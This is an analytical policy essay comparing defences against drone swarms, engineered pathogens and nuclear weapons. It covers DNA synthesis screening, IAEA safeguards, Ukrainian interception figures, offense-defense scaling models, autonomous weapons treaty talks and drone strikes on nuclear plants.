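| Blocking the attack | Jamming, interceptors, lasers, nets | Respirators, clean indoor air | Missile defence, radiation detectors at borders |
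| Limiting harm afterwards | Shelters, emergency medicine | Disease surveillance, treatment, vaccines | Shelter from fallout, emergency medicine |

### Stopping acquisition

Drone parts are hard to restrict because most have ordinary uses. The motors, cameras and batteries in a small attack drone also go into hobby and farm drones. Even long-range military drones depend on commercial parts. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* notes that Russia mass-produces the Iranian-designed Shahed with Western electronics and essential Chinese components. Despite sanctions from dozens of countries, Russia launched 6,462 attack drones in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). Controls work better on explosives, which few private buyers need, and on complete military drones, which few companies make.

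Cheap DNA synthesis has weakened the older controls on dangerous samples, and screening orders could restore some of that protection. A supplier compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, but competitors that skip the checks can charge less. The databases need regular updates because AI design tools can propose sequences unlike any found in nature.

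American screening rules have changed with each administration. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework, and the White House issued its national screening policy in November 2026. A president can change a policy much more easily than a law, which is a good argument for the legislation that scientists and companies asked Congress for earlier that year. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must agree to before it can become law.

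AI developers try to block dangerous help before anyone orders DNA by training models to refuse harmful requests, running separate filters over conversations and banning some accounts. These safeguards have had mixed results. Most novices in the Scale AI trial had little trouble with them, and Anthropic's filters let some worrying research through. Stricter filters would also block more legitimate biologists, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid them. Companies also cannot filter what people do with models downloaded to their own computers.

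Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the Act's code of practice says include help with biological and nuclear weapons. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. These laws make it harder for a company to have no safeguards, but they do not guarantee that the safeguards work.

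Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are easier to control than DNA or drone parts, because they have few civilian uses and relatively few sites hold them. The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also restrict exports of the equipment for making these materials. The group formed after India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Its control lists include equipment for laser enrichment. Lasers have many medical and industrial uses, so exporters have to judge what a buyer intends. But far fewer companies make the specialised equipment for an enrichment plant than make drone motors.

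### Detecting preparation

IAEA inspectors measure material at declared nuclear sites, install cameras and seals, and collect dust that can reveal how far someone has enriched uranium. They aim to notice within about a month if enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb has gone missing.

Hidden plants are much harder to detect. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme while passing its routine inspections. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and lets its inspectors visit undeclared places. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

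Iran's two best-known secret enrichment plants were discovered without the help of routine inspections. An opposition group publicly identified the one at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies found the one near Qom. Both were discovered before they had started enriching uranium, so governments had time to respond. A laser enrichment plant might be harder to spot by its size or electricity use, but it would still need uranium, specialised equipment and skilled staff, all of which can attract attention.

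Inspections also depend on a state's cooperation. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. An attack that damages a known plant can therefore make the rest of the programme harder to monitor.

Biological programmes give much less warning. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its programme, but Western governments understood how large it was only after scientists began to defect in 1989. A small laboratory would be even harder to notice, because vaccine research uses much of the same equipment. DNA suppliers and AI companies may now see signs that a government would miss, such as the research projects Anthropic identified.

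A plot involving thousands of drones would require many people and purchases, which police could notice. Detection becomes harder once a drone is flying. Dan DeBree, a security specialist quoted in Texas A&M University's *Weaponized commercial drones are creating new challenges for national security efforts* (2026), explains that police often find drones by the radio signals between a drone and its operator. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable or by AI may send no such signals. Police then have to rely on radar and acoustic sensors, which can have a short range.

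### Stopping drones in flight

Jamming is one of the cheapest defences against drones, but it works only on drones that need a radio link or satellite navigation. Guns, missiles and interceptor drones can destroy the others. Lasers cost little to fire (the British government estimates about £10 a shot for its DragonFire), but they need a clear view and normally attack one target at a time. Microwave weapons can disable several drones at once at short range. Nets protect roads and vehicles, and concrete shelters protect aircraft.

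No single defence against drones is enough. A drone specialist told CEPA, an American think tank, that the key is "matching the right tool to the right threat and doing it at scale". Ukraine uses a layered network, so that a drone that gets past one defence meets another. The network's results in 2026 show how quickly the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders.

| Period | Weapons counted | Share stopped |
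|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All long-range drones and missiles | 80.2% |
| March 2026 | All long-range drones and missiles | 89.9% |
| Three major strikes, June and July 2026 | Drones | 93–96% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | All long-range drones | About 83% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered drones only | 77.4% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Other long-range drones | 91% |

The first two rows are Defence Ministry figures reported by Euromaidan Press. The third comes from a monitor that the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, helps produce. The November figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). All these figures rest on Ukrainian military reports, which outsiders cannot fully check. The military benefits from looking effective, but it also published the lower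 autumn figures.

Ukraine's success in spring came largely from mass-produced interceptor drones, which had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. The three journalists blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the change. DeBree describes a similar cycle, in which a new drone technology and the defences against it typically take about six months to reach a balance.

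A high interception rate can still let many drones through. In June, Ukraine stopped at least 93 percent of the drones in the largest attack, but 571 got through over the whole month and Russian drones hit 485 places, by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's count. About 325 got through in the last full week of November. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 of these were jet-powered. Jets made up almost 80 percent of the drones that got through that week, though they were nearly 60 percent of those launched. In early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of jet-powered drones and called the other 20 percent "a bloody awful situation for us", according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

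Costs now favour the defender against the older Shaheds. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, puts the price of an interceptor drone at $3,000 to $5,000, and President Zelenskyy says interceptors succeed 68 percent of the time on average. Destroying one Shahed would therefore take about $4,400 to $7,400 worth of interceptors. A Shahed can cost $100,000 or more, but the defender would spend less even if it cost only $20,000. This estimate leaves out radars and crews, and the interceptors for jet-powered drones may cost more.

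The comparison is much worse for the defender if the attacker uses $500 drones. At these prices, an interceptor programme would spend about 9 to 15 times as much on each drone as the attacker did, so defenders need cheaper methods such as jamming and nets. Ukraine does stop many small drones, neutralising more than 43,000 short-range ones in October, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The ministry did not say how many were launched, so this figure does not give an interception rate.

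### Why cities are harder to cover than bases

A military base is small, and its guards can treat any unknown drone as hostile, whereas a city is much larger and has legitimate drones, airports and hospitals. Jamming can disrupt phones and navigation, and a downed drone or missile may fall on a house.

A city needs far more systems to defend it than a military base does, simply because it is larger. If one short-range system can protect everything within two kilometres, it covers about 12.6 square kilometres. That could be enough for a compact base, but Greater London would need at least 125 systems, and more in practice because circles leave gaps unless they overlap. The systems would also need crews at all hours, perhaps for decades, even though an attack might never come.

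Even military bases are less secure than they used to be. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) argues that Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields in June 2025 should worry every military that relies on fences and guard posts, and that protecting bases would take a massive investment in counter-drone systems. If air forces find it expensive to protect their own aircraft, they are unlikely to protect whole cities to the same standard. Governments can more realistically defend a few likely targets, such as stadiums and power stations, and accept less protection elsewhere.

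Defenders can lack the legal authority to stop a drone as well as the equipment. In the United States, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a threatening drone until the Safer Skies Act of December 2025 extended that power to local police. The first officers to arrive may now be able to act, but most forces have little experience of bringing down drones.

Defences that stop only some drones would still make a massacre more expensive. If a city stopped half of them, an attacker would need twice as many to do the same harm, and if it stopped 90 percent, the attacker would need ten times as many. A state might pay for the extra drones, but a terrorist group would have to hide them as well as buy them.

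### Blocking or limiting a biological or nuclear attack

Good respirators and well-filtered air reduce infection by most airborne diseases, including new ones, so health workers could use them before anyone had identified the agent. Stockpiling respirators matters because demand rises everywhere at once in a pandemic. In early 2020, many hospitals ran short of masks within weeks.

Defenders also have more time to respond to a contagious disease than to a drone attack. An outbreak may take weeks or months to reach most of its victims, and early detection leaves more of that time for a response. Hospitals can report unusual cases, and laboratories can test sewage for new pathogens. Both methods work whether or not the outbreak is deliberate.

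Vaccines arrive later but can save far more people. Companies developed the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, but by then the disease had killed more than a million people. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented nearly 20 million deaths in its first year of use. Several governments have since set a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. However, in August 2025 the US government cancelled about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached the public fastest in 2020.

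All of these measures have limits. A vaccine for one disease may not work against another, and some people will refuse vaccination. Treatment helps less if hospitals are full. The only good defence against mirror bacteria may be never to make them.

Defences against nuclear weapons are weakest once a bomb is on its way. American missile defences can try to stop a few long-range missiles but not a large Russian attack. Radiation detectors at ports may find smuggled nuclear material, but not reliably. After an explosion, people can avoid much of the fallout by staying indoors, but shelter does little for those closest to the blast. Most nuclear security policy therefore aims to keep states and terrorists from getting a bomb, and to deter those that have one from using it.

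### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that if attackers and defenders both spend ten times as much, one side often gains an advantage. In several kinds of conflict, they expect increases in spending by both sides to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe an attack with a function, F(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. One way to measure the balance between offense and defense is to hold the ratio of *A* to *D* constant and see how success changes as both increase. They call the result "OD-scaling", short for offensive-then-defensive, if success rises and later falls.

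Their clearest example is a search for software flaws. A program has *N* flaws, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has not found and fixed. If both sides search at random, and the attacker finds *A* flaws while the defender finds and fixes *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* usable flaws. The table uses a program with 10 flaws.

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
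|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender usually find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. As the search continues, the defender finds most of the flaws, leaving few to exploit. Similarly, a small army defending a border leaves gaps, but a large enough one can be strong everywhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern:

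- A defender who fully covers one point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a defender can have only so many in the air at once before they get in one another's way. In the model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* is the number of interceptors, *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits. Doubling both *A* and *D* doubles the expected number of hits, because the exponent stays the same.

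By this formula, if each interceptor succeeds 68 percent of the time and the defender has one for each drone, 32 out of 100 drones get through, or 320 out of 1,000. With two interceptors for each drone, about 100 out of 1,000 get through. The defender can reduce the harm by spending more per attacking drone, but if the numbers of drones and interceptors grow in proportion, more drones get through and more people die.

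Defensive drones might do better than missiles, because they can wait in the air, coordinate and sometimes attack several targets in turn. A defender with enough of them might eventually cover all the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider OD-scaling plausible for drone swarms but "far from certain", and they expect growing swarms to help attackers first. They add that the result is less relevant if defenders rely mostly on guns or other weapons.

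Defence Ministry figures from early 2026 offer some support for the optimistic possibility. They show that Russia used about a quarter more drones and missiles in March than in February, but the number that got through fell from roughly 760 to 665. Ukraine had also introduced better systems in that period, so the fall was not necessarily an effect of scale. Jet-powered drones then changed the contest before either side could adapt to it. The model holds technology constant, which is its main limitation as a guide to this war.

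The model is more useful for thinking about cities. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the defence of one target, such as a group of warships, but a city has many more points to cover. Most cities have hardly any drone defences, so they are at the stage where attackers have the most gaps to exploit. If the model is right, the first large increase in cheap autonomous drones would be the most dangerous, even if defences later caught up.

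Other researchers doubt that new weapons favour attackers as often as people think. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argue in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most writing on the subject has assumed an offensive advantage without testing it. *Swords and Shields*, an article on autonomous weapons, concludes that whether autonomy favours attackers will depend on how armies use it, how reliable it is and what it costs. In Ukraine, the advantage moved in both directions within a year, which fits this caution.

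Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work. A defender may be able to stop a contagious disease from spreading without protecting everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, an outbreak shrinks once slightly more than half of the population is fully immune. Protecting half of a city from drones saves only that half, and the attacker may be able to aim at the rest. However, highly contagious diseases require much wider protection, and vaccines seldom prevent every infection.

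### What the treaties cover

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | None |
| Main rule | Nobody may develop, produce or stockpile them | Only five recognised states may have them | The general laws of war |
| Inspections | None | IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons | None |

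The Biological Weapons Convention has the broadest ban but almost no means of enforcing it. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspections could indeed miss cheats, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for peaceful and military work. But the Soviet Union violated the treaty for years with a large secret programme, and even imperfect inspections might have made a programme of that size harder to hide.

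The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members less equally but has inspectors. It lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons for now, but requires them to pursue disarmament in good faith. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing a bomb. Still, far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s, and the treaty is part of the reason.

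No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, and during the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

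The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, and the United States and Russia both opposed immediate treaty talks. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Instead, a group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

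The supporters made large concessions on the wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose author favours a treaty, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the final night. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The Red Cross has the stronger argument, because the experts must also work by consensus, so the same states can block them again.

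Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, and countries with such fears may be reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

A treaty would affect terrorists only indirectly, by reducing the number of weapons that armies make and could lose or sell. It would also be hard to verify. A ban on weapons designed to hunt people might be easier to defend politically than a ban on all autonomy in weapons, which many armies now use against tanks and other drones.

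### Where extra effort helps most

Extra money can save more lives when it is spent on a smaller threat that is easier to reduce. Suppose one threat causes 10,000 expected deaths a year and another causes 2,000. If an extra $1 billion could reduce the first by 1 percent or the second by 20 percent, spending it on the first would save 100 people and spending it on the second would save 400. But nobody knows the real percentages for most of these defences.

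Better drone defence helps Ukraine immediately and measurably. Raising the interception rate from 83 to 90 percent would have stopped about 130 more drones in the last full week of November. Few investments against a possible future pandemic could help a country under nightly attack as much.

A country at peace has less to gain from defending whole cities against drones than one at war. Armies are already spending heavily on counter-drone technology, which may later benefit civilians. Training police and protecting a few crowded places would cost much less than defending whole cities, and would probably be more useful.

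Pathogen defences look like the best investment for most other countries, because they can save lives even if nobody ever attacks. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. If a pandemic that severe came once every 50 years, it would kill an average of 300,000 people a year. Measures that reduced those deaths by a tenth would save 30,000 people a year, before counting any protection against weapons. The frequency and the reduction are both assumptions, but the benefit would still be large if such pandemics were several times rarer and the measures several times less effective.

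DNA screening is also cheap, because software can do most of the checking and a limited number of companies make most synthetic DNA. Its value depends heavily on how much of the supply is screened, so persuading or requiring suppliers that don't yet screen to do so may do more good than slightly improving the best screening. Screening would not stop a state with its own synthesis equipment or someone who already had a pathogen.

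Spending more on nuclear safeguards may also bring a high return, but money is often not the main obstacle. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, less than the price of two modern fighter jets in many export deals. More inspectors and better analysis of satellite images would help, but they could not make an unwilling government admit inspectors. Since 2010, physicists have sought a public assessment of the proliferation risks of laser enrichment. It would cost very little and would be most useful before the Kentucky plant opens.

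## Do drones make the biological and nuclear dangers worse?

Drones could make nuclear war more likely by starting crises or by turning small clashes into large ones. Even a very small increase in that risk would cause more deaths on average than autonomous weapons would prevent by replacing soldiers. It is unclear whether drones raise the risk, and some past crises suggest the opposite. Drones have also repeatedly hit nuclear power plants and other nuclear sites since 2025, so far without causing a dangerous release of radiation.

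These links are the main reason not to treat drones, pathogens and nuclear weapons as competing threats. A government that neglects drones because nuclear weapons can kill more people may be neglecting a possible cause of nuclear war.

The link with biological weapons is weaker. In *Drones and Biotechnological Weaponry*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), two National Defense University specialists, warn of the convergence of drones, synthetic biology and gene editing. The fear is that a drone could carry a biological agent. But a drone does not help anyone make the agent, which is the harder task for most groups, and it matters least for a contagious disease, which spreads from person to person.

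### How autonomous weapons could start or widen a war

Aguirre, in the Future of Life Institute post that compared the cost of killing with drones and with nuclear weapons, also argues that autonomous weapons make war between major powers more likely. Leaders may be more willing to attack if none of their own soldiers are at risk and they expect to kill fewer bystanders. They may also hope nobody can prove who attacked. Because these weapons depend on software, which changes faster than ships or aircraft, a major power could quickly lose its military advantage and feel threatened.

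Aguirre worries most about autonomous weapons that fight one another. An army wants to know what its own weapons will do, but an enemy can exploit predictable weapons. Both sides therefore have reason to make their weapons less predictable, as well as faster. Two forces with such weapons could start fighting by mistake and escalate before anyone had time to stop them.

Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The victims were on the same side, so there was no risk of retaliation. A similar mistake between two hostile nuclear powers could be much more dangerous.

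### How small an increase would matter

Aguirre compares two versions of the same war. In the first, human soldiers fight, *N* of them die, and the war has a probability *Pn* of becoming nuclear and killing *M* people. In the second, machines replace the soldiers, so the *N* deaths do not happen, but the probability of nuclear war is *Py*.

The expected deaths are *N* + *Pn* × *M* with human soldiers and *Py* × *M* with machines. Subtracting the first from the second gives the expected deaths that autonomy adds:

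(*Py* − *Pn*) × *M* − *N*

Aguirre's post gives a different result, (*Py* − *Pn*) × (*M* − *N*), which does not follow from the post's own terms. Under that formula, autonomy causes a net loss of life whenever it raises the chance of nuclear war at all, whereas under the correct one the increase must be large enough to outweigh the soldiers' lives saved. The table assumes that 50,000 soldiers would die and that a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people.

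| Change in the chance of nuclear war | Change in expected nuclear deaths | Soldiers saved | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 0.005 percentage points | 50,000 fewer | 50,000 | 100,000 fewer deaths |
| Up 0.001 points | 10,000 more | 50,000 | 40,000 fewer deaths |
| Up 0.005 points | 50,000 more | 50,000 | No change |
| Up 0.1 points | 1 million more | 50,000 | 950,000 more deaths |

An increase of 0.005 percentage points in the probability of nuclear war, or one chance in 20,000, is enough to cancel the gain. Aguirre's argument still holds after the correction because a nuclear war would kill far more people than the war he starts with. If a nuclear war killed 7 billion people, the top of his range, an increase of only about 0.0007 percentage points would cancel the gain.

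His model also favors autonomous weapons by assuming that a war between machines kills nobody unless it becomes nuclear. Drones in Ukraine have spared some soldiers from having to get close to the enemy, but they also cause most of the casualties on both sides. A war would have to be fought almost entirely between machines to save all *N* lives, and even then it would probably kill civilians.

The weak point is the assumption that *Py* is higher than *Pn*, meaning that autonomous weapons raise the chance of nuclear war. If they instead lowered it by 0.005 points, the benefit of using machines would double, as the first row shows. A small effect on that chance therefore matters a great deal, but the arithmetic cannot show whether autonomous weapons raise or lower it.

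### The case that machines would save more lives

The online critic who doubted that small drones could devastate a city also answered this argument, saying that automation could save lives. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states when the critic wrote, so cutting those deaths by a quarter would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years. The critic admitted that a 10 percent rise in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought it too pessimistic to expect such a rise.

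The 10 percent is Aguirre's example, and it means a proportional increase, such as from 10 percent to 11 percent. The next table compares the critic's estimate with the low and high ends of Aguirre's figures for the next few decades, and with the middle values the critic suggested.

| Chance of nuclear war without autonomy | Deaths in a nuclear war | Expected deaths added by a 10% rise | Rise that would cancel 650,000 lives saved |
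|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

The critic's argument holds only in the first row. With the middle values, a 10 percent rise would cause about 60 times as many deaths as automation prevented. Later in the exchange, the critic acknowledged that the risk of escalation to nuclear war seemed much more important than some of the direct effects. Wars have become deadlier since then, but doubling the lives saved would not change the result in the second or third row.

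The critic argues more persuasively that machines might make escalation less likely. If the first clash in a crisis destroys only machines, the public has less reason to demand revenge, and one government can pay the other compensation. Quick reactions could also deter a surprise attack, because the attacker could no longer count on a slow response. In a separate essay, the critic accepted that escalation problems would probably get worse overall, but thought these effects would reduce the danger.

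The same essay questioned whether sparing soldiers' lives would lead to many more wars. If half of the people killed in a typical war are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. The critic thought such an increase unlikely, because governments would still fear for their own civilians and have many other reasons to avoid war. But the calculation leaves out nuclear war, and a small increase in wars between nuclear powers could matter more than a large increase in other wars.

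Two episodes between the United States and Iran support the idea that whether a drone incident escalates depends on whether people are killed. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to retaliate but called off the strikes, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Losing only a drone made it easier for him to hold back. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, which brought the two countries closer to war. Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops, and hours later its air defence operators shot down a Ukrainian airliner that they had mistaken for an attack, killing all 176 people on board.

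In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, sent large numbers of drones against each other during a four-day conflict. By the last day, both sides were also attacking air bases, and they then agreed to a ceasefire. We can't tell from one conflict whether the drones gave each government a way to respond without risking pilots or kept the fighting going long enough for it to spread.

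### Drone attacks on Russia's nuclear forces

Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian nuclear forces are the most direct test so far of whether such attacks lead to nuclear war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that helps to warn of incoming nuclear missiles. On 1 June 2025, in an operation it called Spider's Web, Ukraine struck Russian airfields, targeting bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. The operation used 117 drones, according to *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, an article on the blog Missile Matters.

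Estimates of the damage vary. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that President Zelenskyy claimed the attack had damaged or destroyed 34 percent of Russia's bombers that carry strategic cruise missiles, and that Ukrainian officials later said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. According to the Missile Matters article, analysts at Jane's, a defence intelligence company, confirmed that at least 22 aircraft were destroyed or heavily damaged. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay published by a Stanford University institute, reports Ukraine's claim that some of the damaged planes were used for nuclear command and control.

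Attacks like these are dangerous because a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons, or its ability to see an attack coming, may decide to use those weapons while it can. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use after an attack on facilities that its nuclear forces need to respond. It also allows nuclear use in response to a massive air attack across the border, and lists drones among the weapons that such an attack could include. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia on some nights, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon.

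The Atlantic Council concluded from Spider's Web that strategists exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation after conventional attacks. Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, also noted that Russia had no major response, but it worried that Ukraine might now expect to attack Russia's missile bases or nuclear submarine facilities as safely as it had attacked the bombers. That could be a mistake, because bombers are less central to Russia's nuclear operations than missiles and submarines.

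The cautious reading is better supported. If every attack like Spider's Web had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, Russia would still hold back 99 times out of 100. Yet 1 percent is 200 times the increase that cancels the gain in Aguirre's calculation. We would need to see about 60,000 such attacks without a nuclear response to be 95 percent confident that the chance per attack was below that threshold of 0.005 percent. Russia's restraint is good evidence that attacks on nuclear forces don't lead almost automatically to nuclear war, but it can't rule out a small risk that would still cancel the gain.

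Aguirre most fears a fight between two autonomous forces, which might leave people much less time to decide how to respond. The attack didn't test this either, because people in Ukraine planned it and people in Russia had plenty of time to decide.

The attack may still have lasting effects. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Maxim Starchak warned that it could create uncertainty about how Russia will develop its nuclear forces while arms control is not working. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A country that fears for its bombers might build better shelters for them, which would make a crisis safer. It might instead rely more on missiles it can launch at short notice, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

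Cheap drones also let more countries threaten a nuclear arsenal. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and a much smaller air force than Russia, but it used drones to destroy aircraft that Russia cannot easily replace. In the past, mainly other nuclear powers could threaten nuclear forces deep inside a large country. Now a nuclear power has to consider that a smaller neighbour might attack those forces in a conventional war.

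### Strikes on nuclear power plants

A damaged nuclear power plant can release radioactive material over a wide area, although it cannot explode like a nuclear bomb. An attacker could therefore use drones to cause radiological harm without obtaining any radioactive material. In the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, radiation killed hardly anyone, but more than 150,000 people left their homes, and more than 2,000 deaths were linked to the evacuation and its aftermath. Reactors have strong protective buildings and several safety systems, so most drone strikes would not release radioactive material.

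On 14 February 2025 a drone hit the steel structure that covers the reactor destroyed at Chornobyl in 1986. It started a fire, but radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt, according to the IAEA's *Update 275* (2025). The structure was meant to last for about a century, but in December the IAEA's *Update 331* reported that it could no longer perform its main safety functions, including keeping radioactive material inside. Its supports had no permanent damage, and nothing dangerous had escaped.

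On 17 May 2026, a drone strike started a fire in a generator at Barakah, a working nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates. The generator was outside the plant's inner perimeter, but one reactor lost its outside electricity supply and needed emergency diesel generators. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that a direct hit on the plant could release a substantial amount of radioactivity, according to the United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*. In a later statement to the agency's board, he called the strike "a serious compromise of nuclear safety" (IAEA, 2026).

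World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that the plant's staff restored outside power quickly and that an IAEA team later judged their response effective. The drone was one of three that entered the country, and air defences had stopped the other two. That rate would be a modest success on a battlefield, but a nuclear plant needs a much higher one.

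The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces have held since March 2022, has had the most trouble. Its six reactors are shut down and produce far less heat than working ones, but they still need electricity for cooling. The plant lost all outside power for the 15th time in the war on 26 April 2026, according to the IAEA's *Update 348*. By early June it had had an 18th outage, lasting 15 hours, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026). The first 15 outages came over about 50 months and the next three within six weeks. Drones may not have caused them, since other fighting also damages power lines, but a drone injured Russian soldiers who were clearing mines so that engineers could repair the main line.

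Attacks on staff are another danger, because a plant needs trained people to keep it safe. In July the IAEA condemned the reported killing of Zaporizhzhia's chief engineer, according to *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (World Nuclear News, 2026). In August a drone exploded at a bus stop that workers use, killing one person and injuring others. *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* (Xinhua, 2026) reports 16 casualties in total. Another drone killed a plant worker on 9 November, according to *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026).

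In September 2026 a drone also struck a cooling tower at Russia's Kursk nuclear plant, according to Free Press Journal's *IAEA Condemns Drone Strike On Russia’s Kursk Nuclear Plant Cooling Tower* (2026). The reactor kept running, and the IAEA received no report of a fire.

None of these strikes caused a dangerous release, which is evidence that nuclear plants can withstand some attacks. But most of the drones hit equipment, outer structures or people rather than a working reactor, so the strikes are better evidence of how plants cope with damage around them than of what a direct hit would do.

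### Blame and inspections

Aguirre's critic asked in 2020 whether there had been any drone attacks that nobody claimed. The attack on Barakah shows that blame can be hard to assign even when everyone knows which war an attack belongs to. The United Nations' summary of the Security Council meeting called the drones Iranian, and the American representative blamed Iran, acting either directly or through its proxies. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Calls for Strengthened International Protection of Peaceful Nuclear Facilities* (2026) said the drones came from Iraqi territory. Both accounts could be right, because Iran supports armed groups in Iraq, but the best response may depend on whether Iran ordered the attack.

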